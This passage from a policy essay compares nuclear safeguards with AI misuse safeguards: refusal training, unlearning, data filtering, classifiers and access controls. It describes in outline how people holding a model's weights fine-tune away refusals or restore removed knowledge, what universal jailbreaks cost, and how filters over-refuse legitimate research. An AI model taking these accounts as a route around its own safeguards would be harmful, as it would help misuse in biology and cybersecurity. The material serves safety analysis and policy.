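The two explanations also overlap. American pressure on South Korea and Taiwan worked because both needed American protection and nuclear fuel, but their treaty commitments also gave Washington a standard to hold them to. In Iran, intelligence agencies and exiles pointed to secret sites, and inspectors then produced evidence that governments unwilling to trust American intelligence could accept. Institutions probably made cheating harder to do and easier to prove, while alliances and outside pressure more often determined whether a government stopped. Nobody can measure how much each contributed, because there is no comparable world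 without the treaty.

South Korea may eventually provide better evidence. It is a treaty member, and inspectors have access to its nuclear plants. Yet for years polls have found that about 70 percent of South Koreans want their country to have its own nuclear weapons. If the government moved towards building a bomb because it no longer trusted American protection, that would suggest the alliance had restrained it more than inspections had.

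## Safeguards built into AI models and how well they hold

Carter hoped engineers would build reactors that people could use widely without getting help with weapons, and some AI developers hope to do the same with language models. This is difficult because a model that explains immunology to a student or repairs a company's software might also help someone grow a pathogen or break into a power station's computers.

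Some evidence suggests that such help would be useful. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models, describes a study in which people without a scientific background wrote plans for a laboratory procedure involving viruses. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI models as for those who had only the internet. Someone would still have to carry out the plan, which is much harder than writing it.

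### Weights, and who has them

A language model consists mainly of billions of numbers, called weights, which a fairly short program uses to predict the next piece of text. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous collection of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The model gains most of its knowledge at this stage. Fine-tuning is further training that changes how a model behaves or adds to what it knows. It takes far less computation than pretraining, and companies routinely use it to adapt a model to their own documents.

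People who use a hosted model send their requests to the developer's servers and have no access to the weights. The developer can check their requests, block an answer, ban a customer or replace the model at short notice. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and fine-tune it, and the developer can neither see what they do with it nor take it back. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, notes that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace.

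The most capable models are usually hosted, but open-weight models are close behind. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) put the gap at less than a year, and the UK AI Security Institute cited estimates of four to eight months. If a dangerous ability appears in a hosted model, people may be able to download a model with a similar ability within a year.

Developers have tried five main kinds of safeguard.

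| Safeguard | What the developer changes | Who can undo or avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | How the model responds to dangerous requests | Anyone with the weights; sometimes outsiders |
| Unlearning | How easily the model can use knowledge it already has | Anyone with the weights; sometimes outsiders |
| Tamper resistance | How the weights respond to fine-tuning | People with the weights and enough persistence |
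| Data filtering | What the model learns in the first place | People who can supply the missing material |
| Filters around a hosted model | Which requests and answers get through | Anyone with the weights; sometimes outsiders |

### Training a model to refuse

In refusal training, the developer gives the model dangerous requests and rewards it for declining them. The knowledge needed to answer those requests stays in the weights, so anyone who has the weights can train the model to comply with them.

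Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained the larger version to comply with unsafe requests by rewarding it when it did. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model almost entirely stopped refusing and got no worse at general science questions.

They then tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an adversary with a skilled technical team and millions of dollars for computing, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods, collected specialist data and trained the model to use a web browser.

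The altered gpt-oss model scored one point higher than o3, a hosted OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It scored about the same as o3 on tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, and worse in cybersecurity. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss stayed below that level even after the alteration.

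So the case for releasing gpt-oss depended on the model being too weak to be very dangerous. Its refusals can't have counted for much, because the researchers had removed them. The same argument would not justify releasing a much stronger model.

OpenAI also argued that, on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well. This argument is reasonable for a single release. But if every developer relies on it, each can release a slightly more capable model than the last, and open-weight models could become dangerous without any one release seeming to add much risk.

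### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning targets the knowledge itself. After pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights to disrupt the model's handling of one subject while preserving the rest. One well-known method, RMU, pushes the model's internal representation of the unwanted subject towards random noise. The model then does badly on questions about that subject, as if it had forgotten it.

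Models mostly do not forget what unlearning is meant to remove. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of unlearning methods, describes experiments by Łucki and colleagues on a model treated with one such method, RMU. Fine-tuning the model on as few as 10 examples unrelated to the removed subject restored most of its hazardous abilities. Ten unrelated examples cannot teach a model virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Łucki and colleagues concluded that existing methods mainly hide knowledge and are not meaningfully more robust than refusal training.

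Those results apply to people who hold the weights, but people without them can sometimes recover the knowledge too. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) reports that knowledge which seemed gone when researchers asked single questions often came back in a longer conversation. Stronger unlearning helped, but mainly by making the model's behaviour more rigid.

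### Making the weights resist fine-tuning

In 2024, several groups tried to make safeguards that would survive fine-tuning. The best-known method, TAR, trained a model against simulated attacks so that real ones would make little progress. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) cite later tests in which TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. They considered it too resource-intensive and delicate to use in their own experiments. Other studies they cite found that attackers could consistently undo existing tamper-resistance methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights.

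Part of the problem was that researchers testing their own defences used different attacks, made different assumptions about the attacker and measured different results, which made their studies hard to compare (*TamperBench*, 2026). *TamperBench* tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against the same nine kinds of tampering. Without a common test like this, a claim of tamper resistance may mean only that the defence's inventors did not find an attack that worked.

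Researchers are still trying to build safeguards that resist fine-tuning. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes "weight locking" for genomic models, which learn from DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. Weight locking makes common kinds of fine-tuning less effective at restoring restricted knowledge of viruses, without otherwise changing how the model works. The claim is modest, and after TAR it would be worth seeing whether the method holds up when other people attack it.

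### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The most promising results so far come from keeping a model from learning the material at all. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For some, they first removed documents about biology that someone might misuse. Their simplest filter removed any document with at least two terms from a list. In another version, a small AI model checked some of the removed documents and put back those it judged harmless.

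The stricter filter removed about 8 percent of the pretraining documents, including much harmless biology. Checking documents with the small AI model took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

The researchers tested what the models had failed to learn with WMDP-Bio, the usual test, which asks multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. They found that always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent, when guessing among four options should score 25. So they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They did as well as the unfiltered model on subjects unrelated to biology.

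The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps, more than ten times what earlier methods had managed. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the filtered knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles the model's processing of a subject.

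The protection is less impressive when measured in money. Each attack took about 17 hours on two powerful chips, which would probably cost little more than $100 to rent, and a longer attack would not cost much more. O'Brien and colleagues thought that finding good text to train on would be harder. The WMDP datasets and tests had cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien's team estimated that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help.

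The difficulty of restoring knowledge removed from a model would stop most amateurs, but not a government or a well-funded group. The knowledge also has to be restored only once, because whoever does it can publish the altered weights for everyone else. People already share versions of open-weight models with the refusals removed.

### Can filtering do better?

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, which let them keep the harmless parts of a text. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because they could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities. After filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing.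 Removing whole documents only reduced performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing.

Restoring the knowledge was much easier than you would expect from the first figure. Restoring the filtered model's medical performance took about 13 times as much fine-tuning text as it took for a model treated with RMU, but RMU is a weak baseline.

Filtering also worked better as models got larger, which is encouraging because leading models are far larger than any in these experiments. But larger models also relearned the subject with less fine-tuning, relative to the amount of pretraining they had received. It isn't clear how these two trends would combine in a leading model. A model that reasons well might also infer some of the missing facts from the science left in its training data.

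In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. As they trained a model on filtered text, they regularly adjusted its weights to make it worse at predicting medical text. A one-billion-weight model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. The improvement is large, but this test also used a small model and a harmless subject.

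Removing only some of the biology data from a model's training set seems to do little to reduce its ability in biology. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without that cut. The two models may differ in other ways, but the result is not surprising, because most facts that matter appear in more than one document and a model can learn them from the half that remains.

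Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models did not reliably become harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests. Hacking skill is probably hard to filter out, because much of it is ordinary programming, which developers want their models to be able to do.

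Biological models raise a similar difficulty because the dangerous material is often useful to medical researchers. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left certain viral genomes out of its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work showing that fine-tuning Evo 2 on those genomes improved some of its risky abilities.

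The same paper describes an alternative in which the developer confines the dangerous knowledge to a small set of weights during training and deletes those weights before releasing the model to the public. Trusted users can still get the complete model, so legitimate researchers do not have to lose the knowledge.

### Supplying the missing information

A filtered model lacks certain facts, but it can still use them if it is given a text that contains them. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract that contained the answer.

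This is a serious weakness because many AI products can search the web. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to browse because OpenAI had previously found that browsing substantially raised scores on biological risk tests.

With circuit breaking added, filtered models tended to get the questions wrong even when given the answer. But none of the defences, alone or together, held when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

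O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right documents for a model could also read them without it, so the model may add little. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a strong model that can collect hundreds of papers, resolve the contradictions between them and explain the result to a beginner. Their experiment can't settle the matter, because its questions were meant to be easy for a non-expert to answer with the abstract in hand. It tested whether the models could look something up, which demands much less than planning an experiment or working out why one had failed.

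With a hosted model, the same weakness could be useful, because the developer could keep the sensitive facts in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users.

### Filters around a hosted model

A developer that keeps the weights to itself can also put filters around the model. These are usually smaller AI models, called classifiers, that check requests and answers and stop an exchange that looks dangerous. Users of a hosted model have to get past these filters, while people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can leave them out.

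A jailbreak is a method of getting past a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks work for only one request or a narrow set of requests. A universal jailbreak works for most dangerous requests in a subject, so it is far more useful to an attacker.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its filters constitutional classifiers because it trains them from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a programme that offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, using ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours, and nobody found one that gave full detail on most of the questions.

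The filtering system added 23 percent to the computing needed to run the model and refused 0.38 percent of real users' requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that refused 0.05 percent of requests and used less than a twentieth as much computing for filtering as the previous generation.

Paid testers attacked each of the four versions being compared. The table shows the number of high-risk jailbreaks, meaning those that got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

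| Version | Test queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Request and answer checked together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | None |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | None |

The four complete jailbreaks of the previous generation took testers an average of 27 hours each, and the one complete jailbreak of the next version took 100 hours. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version and needed 30 hours to find its one high-risk jailbreak.

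These numbers are too small to show that the final version is the strongest. If it were only as strong as the third version, testers would still have found at most one jailbreak in 198,000 queries almost half the time, assuming the queries were independent. Even at the previous generation's rate, the chance of such a result would have been about 12 percent. The third version also did better inside the programme than outside it. Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts working separately found universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools.

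The filters can still make an attack less useful when they fail to stop it. Two methods that got past the earlier filters also made the model much less capable, lowering its score on a difficult science test from 74 percent to 49 percent with one method and 32 percent with the other. The gap between those two scores suggests that attackers may find methods that do less damage.

The UK AI Security Institute has since built an automated attack that got past both Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The institute advises developers to look for suspicious patterns across many requests as well as checking each exchange.

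### What it costs an outsider to get through

By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, but some had become much harder to break. It compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than seven hours to break the second. The institute expects a novice would take far longer.

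Developers have built stronger safeguards against biological misuse than against most other kinds. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's testing team, described a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the same team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

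How well a model resisted attack depended much more on the effort its developer put into safeguards than on the model's general ability. The institute found that general ability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance between models.

A test by FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, shows how much safeguards differ between developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for four leading models of the time with the group's own automated tools. The test covered chemical, biological and cyber attacks, among other subjects.

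- For Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every subject cost $58, and one for cyber attacks alone cost $24.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300.
- For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the group found no universal jailbreak and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

FAR.AI warns that these figures are for a low-effort attacker and that an expert could break the safeguards considerably more easily. It also held back some attacks, so passing the test does not show that a model is secure. Even $14,000 would not deter a serious criminal group. The low figures are more worrying because an attacker can choose which model to use. Strong protection on two models does little good if a third is nearly as capable and costs $58 to break.

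### Repairing a safeguard

A large advantage of hosted models is that their developers can repair them. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Claude Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this bypass was minor because every other model the company tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic was judging its own product, though it says that U.S. government testers also found the safeguards very strong.

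After a government order restricted access, Anthropic suspended the model for all users. By the end of the month it had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It could not have taken either step with copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. Anthropic also acknowledged that it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

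The UK AI Security Institute likewise does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. The cost of building a model with a given ability has fallen quickly, so dangerous abilities will probably reach developers who do little to protect them. The institute thinks protecting the leading models is still worthwhile because it delays this, giving governments and others time to prepare. They may not get much time if open-weight models remain only four to eight months behind the leading ones.

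### Harmless requests

A stricter filter stops more attacks but also more legitimate work. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless, and the new classifier blocked still more routine coding and debugging.

An average refusal rate can hide this problem. If a filter refuses one request in 2,000 across all users, most people will never notice, but nearly all the refusals may fall on the few who work in biology or computer security.

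*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) measured both kinds of error in biology, using 16 combinations of AI models and the software that lets them carry out tasks. The models missed many dangerous requests that testers had disguised, and refused a significant share of routine research. Developers' filters blocked so many requests that only a fraction reached the stage where the model could examine the biology in detail. At that stage, models sometimes detected a threat that the simpler filters had missed.

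Refusal rates varied widely between developers, which suggests they disagree about how much useful research to give up for safety. *BioSecBench-Refusal* argues that a chatbot open to anyone should not be held to the same standard as a service for verified scientists. A filter that sees only the text of a request often cannot tell whether it comes from a vaccine researcher or someone pretending to be one.

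## Controls on AI misuse outside the model

Developers and governments can also control who uses a model, who has its weights, which chips it runs on and what materials people can buy to carry out a plan. These controls, most of which are voluntary, are the closest AI has to the evaluation's institutional measures, because they govern who holds something dangerous and on what terms.

| Control | Who operates it | Status in December 2026 |
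|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Developers | Voluntary |
| Staged or withheld release | Developers | Voluntary |
| Security of weights | Developers | Legal duty in the EU for the most capable models, otherwise mostly voluntary |
| Limits on copying a model through its answers | Developers | Terms of service |
| Controls on chips and remote computing | U.S. government | Law |
| Screening of DNA orders | DNA suppliers | Mostly voluntary |
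| Outside testing | Government institutes and private evaluators | Mostly voluntary |
| Compulsory testing by licensed testers | Nobody yet | Proposed in the United States |

### Checking the customer

A company that hosts its own model can ask a customer for an identity document and evidence of a job or research project, then relax its filters for that customer. Since April 2025, OpenAI has asked organisations for a government identity document before they can use some of its more advanced models in their own software. With such checks, a vaccine laboratory could get help that a public chatbot would refuse, and the company would know whom to contact if the laboratory's requests seemed unusual.

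Checking customers mainly stops amateurs and people who need to stay anonymous. A criminal can use a stolen account, and a government can get access through a real institute with real employees. It also does nothing about open-weight models.

Companies that rent out computing power could check their customers too. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers, but it left office without finishing the rule.

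### Releasing models slowly, or not at all

In 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, for nine months because it feared misuse. Six months into that period, two graduate students released their own model of the same size.

Developers now use staged release for much more capable models. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but limit its most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers at first. If those testers defend important systems, they can repair flaws before attackers can use the same abilities.

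Companies can also withhold what a model has discovered. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the U.S. government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

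Anthropic does publish some of this work. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a simplified version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. It seems sensible to publish attacks that nobody can use and withhold those that someone might, but outsiders have to trust the companies to tell the difference.

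Withholding the December findings will work only for a while. Two companies found the weaknesses independently, so a third could too, and the joint statement notes that other countries have research laboratories. The delay is still valuable because it gives people time to switch to newer encryption standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027. Withholding would achieve less against a danger with no ready remedy.

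### Guarding the weights

Anyone who steals a hosted model's weights can remove its safeguards, so the weights have to stay secure for as long as the model is dangerous, even if the developer never releases it.

Nevo and colleagues (2024), in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, listed 38 ways to attack a developer and defined five levels of security, from one meant to stop amateurs to one meant to stop the most capable governments. They thought the highest level would take years to reach and would probably require help from national security agencies. Ordinary precautions, such as limiting how many employees can copy the weights, can stop most criminals, but a government can also recruit or threaten an employee.

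Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no security incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay suggests Anthropic did not consider its existing security good enough for the next model.

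The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect them adequately against theft. In the United States, a rule from January 2025 would have controlled exports of some model weights, but the Trump administration never enforced it and formally removed the category covering them in November 2026. Dropping this control probably matters little for theft, because thieves would ignore export rules.

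### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. This gives the new model some of the stronger model's ability. The developer doesn't need access to the stronger model's weights and doesn't have to copy its safeguards.

On 8 September 2026, three U.S. security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competitors. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reported that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique.

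Reuters' sources disagreed about how much distillation had helped Chinese developers. An American official said Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the developers called it one factor among several. Outsiders cannot easily check, because a finished model does not include a record of its training data.

Developers can look for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts, but a determined competitor can spread its requests over many accounts or buy access through someone else. Developers can make this slower and more expensive, but they can't prevent it while they sell answers to the public. This matters for misuse because several of the accused companies publish their weights, so an ability that began behind one company's filters could end up in a model that anyone can download.

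### Chips and rented computing

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and American companies design most of the best ones. The United States has restricted exports of these chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries' data centres. The U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule in November to prevent this.

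*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains how the rule works. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A company based elsewhere also counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those places. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

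The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips of about the same speed, or 2.7 times the limit. The rule therefore covers projects far smaller than those of the leading American companies.

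The licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows, so a customer can still evade it by hiding who its owners are. Smugglers can move chips, and a company can divide its work among data centres that each stay under the limit. BIS anticipated some of this. It counts linked data centres together, covers changes of use after export, and now requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

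Chip controls can slow a company or government that wants to build a leading model. They do very little to stop someone from misusing a finished one, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. OpenAI, for example, designed the larger version of gpt-oss to run on a single data-centre chip.

### Screening DNA orders

Somebody who has used AI to plan a biological attack still needs the materials. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous viruses and toxins, and check that the customer is a genuine laboratory. If the software finds a match, an expert reviews the order before the company ships anything. This works whichever AI model the customer used, and even if they didn't use one.

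Many large DNA suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009 through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Screening is most useful against people without a laboratory or professional contacts. A government can make its own DNA, and anyone else can look for a supplier that doesn't screen or buy a benchtop machine that makes DNA.

The screening has been patchy. In a test that became public in 2024, researchers at MIT ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them filled the orders. AI also makes screening harder. Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening programs missed many of them. Software suppliers then updated their programs, which caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. This is a good result for a repair, but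 the suppliers learned of the weakness from people who were looking for it and chose to tell them.

In 2024 the U.S. government told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen orders. The policy did not cover private buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version.

### Testing and licensing

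American developers mostly decide for themselves whether to let outsiders test their models. On 29 September 2026, six of them signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

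California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to get the state's permission before releasing a model. The state is still working out how to implement the law, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examines that process. China requires companies to register many public AI services and assess their security before launch, although much of that assessment concerns political and other forbidden content.

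Amodei wants federal law to go much further. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the proposals he published on 30 November:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or private testers they license, would have to test the models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control.
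- The government could block a model's release, or even its training and internal use.
- Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- Developers would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve its successors, and the law would moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

Anthropic has already adopted parts of this voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators. But a company that chooses its own evaluators can also dismiss them, and has a reason to pick lenient ones. An earlier Anthropic proposal, described by The Decoder, would address this by having someone rate evaluators and assign them to companies. It would also set security requirements for model weights.

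The power to block models would not be entirely new, since a government order restricted access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Amodei wants a defined procedure for such decisions so that they are not arbitrary or secret.

### Who would benefit from the rules

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which a regulated industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that compliance has fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can absorb but a business with many small custom models cannot. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he placed responsibility for safety on the developers.

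Sacks had made a more specific complaint in October about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but he expected it to reach most of Silicon Valley eventually.

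He has a point about the threshold, which is a tenth of California's, and more companies will cross any fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper. Congress could set a higher one and raise it over time, but that would leave out more of the smaller models that people can download and alter, which safety advocates also worry about. The companies most able to afford the rules are also the ones building the most capable models, so Anthropic's ability to bear the cost does not show that the tests are unnecessary.

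Critics who want more regulation distrust Amodei's position too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. Amodei's November proposals partly address this concern, because they would give the final decision to the government.

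None of this is law yet. VandeHei and Allen found no new legislation and no real enforcement in the 11 weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown in September. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to act, but one of the academics Stanton interviewed expected Trump to veto any bill they passed.

### No inspectorate

No organisation inspects AI developers as the IAEA inspects nuclear plants. The UK AI Security Institute relies largely on developers' cooperation to test models before release. The closest equivalent is the European Commission, which since August 2026 has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. But it has no programme of routine inspections, and its authority covers only companies that offer their models in the EU.

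The United States and China have no inspection agreement either. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI and a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), but he gave no details. A hotline could help one government warn the other about an accident or an attack, but it does not let either check what the other's developers are building.

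## Where the nuclear verdict applies to AI and where it does not

The nuclear evaluation found that technical barriers do much to stop a thief but little to stop a government. That verdict depended mainly on who controls the thing being protected, so the same reasoning might apply to AI models. Nobody appears to have published this comparison before, which leaves no earlier version to check it against. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover attempts at secrecy before the first atomic bomb, arms races, the IAEA and the regulation of power stations, but the review never mentions the evaluation.

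### The argument, step by step

In the AI version, the plant's owner becomes whoever holds a model's weights: the developer, someone who has stolen them, or anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model. The thief becomes an outsider who can only send requests to a hosted model. The four steps of the nuclear argument then read:

1. A model-level safeguard is part of the weights, which the holder controls.
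2. The holder can remove it by fine-tuning, or avoid it by supplying the missing information or using another model.
3. Either course takes time, money and skill, but many holders have enough of all three.
4. The safeguard therefore delays a determined holder without preventing misuse.

The argument's first step does not apply to outsiders, who cannot change a hosted model's weights and have to get past its safeguards instead. Safeguards should therefore be most effective against outsiders and least effective against people who hold the weights.

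An outsider who jailbreaks a hosted model differs from a nuclear thief because he has to come back to the model for each new answer, while a thief who gets away with plutonium no longer needs the plant. Stealing the model's weights is closer to stealing plutonium, because it makes the outsider a holder of the model.

### How well the prediction fits

The prediction fits experiments in which the attacker holds the model's weights. OpenAI's researchers removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals. Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of what an unlearning method had hidden. Data filtering did better. O'Brien and colleagues thought an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars to overcome it, but that cost would not stop a government.

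Outsiders' attempts to break models' safeguards have had mixed results. The UK AI Security Institute's expert needed more than seven hours to break one leading model, yet by late 2025 the institute had broken every system it had tested. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two leading models but broke Grok 4.5 for $58. Restoring filtered knowledge to an open-weight model would probably cost far more, so a careless developer's hosted model can be easier to misuse than a carefully filtered one that anyone can download.

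The evaluation called technical measures "powerful" against theft, but that word would overstate what they can do against AI misuse. Rescorla (2026), in a paper on AI and security policy, judged it impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users.

The cost of a single attack also doesn't reflect how long the attack keeps working. Anthropic blocked a newly discovered bypass of Claude Fable 5 within weeks, but once someone removes a safeguard from downloaded weights, it stays removed.

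Much of a hosted model's protection comes from safeguards outside the weights, such as filters, account checks and secure servers. These resemble a nuclear plant's fences and guards more than they resemble co-processing or spiking. They work because outsiders cannot switch them off, but someone who steals the weights can run the model without them. This supports the evaluation's conclusion that who holds the material matters more than how engineers modify it.

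Combining safeguards also helps more against outsiders than against people who have the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* concluded that all current techniques are flawed, but that layering them can offer much stronger protection. Suppose a hosted model has three layers that each stop 90 percent of attempts, and that they fail independently. An outsider has to get past all three in the same exchange, which would happen in one attempt in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Someone with the weights can often defeat the layers one at a time and check the result after each, so each extra layer adds to the work rather than multiplying the odds against success.

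Real layers may share weaknesses, so one in 1,000 is optimistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that there is little evidence on how well safeguards work across the varied ways people use AI, and that developers differ widely in how much they disclose. The prediction has passed a test, but in the laboratory, where researchers choose the attacks.

### Comparing the measures

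Some nuclear and AI measures sound alike without working alike.

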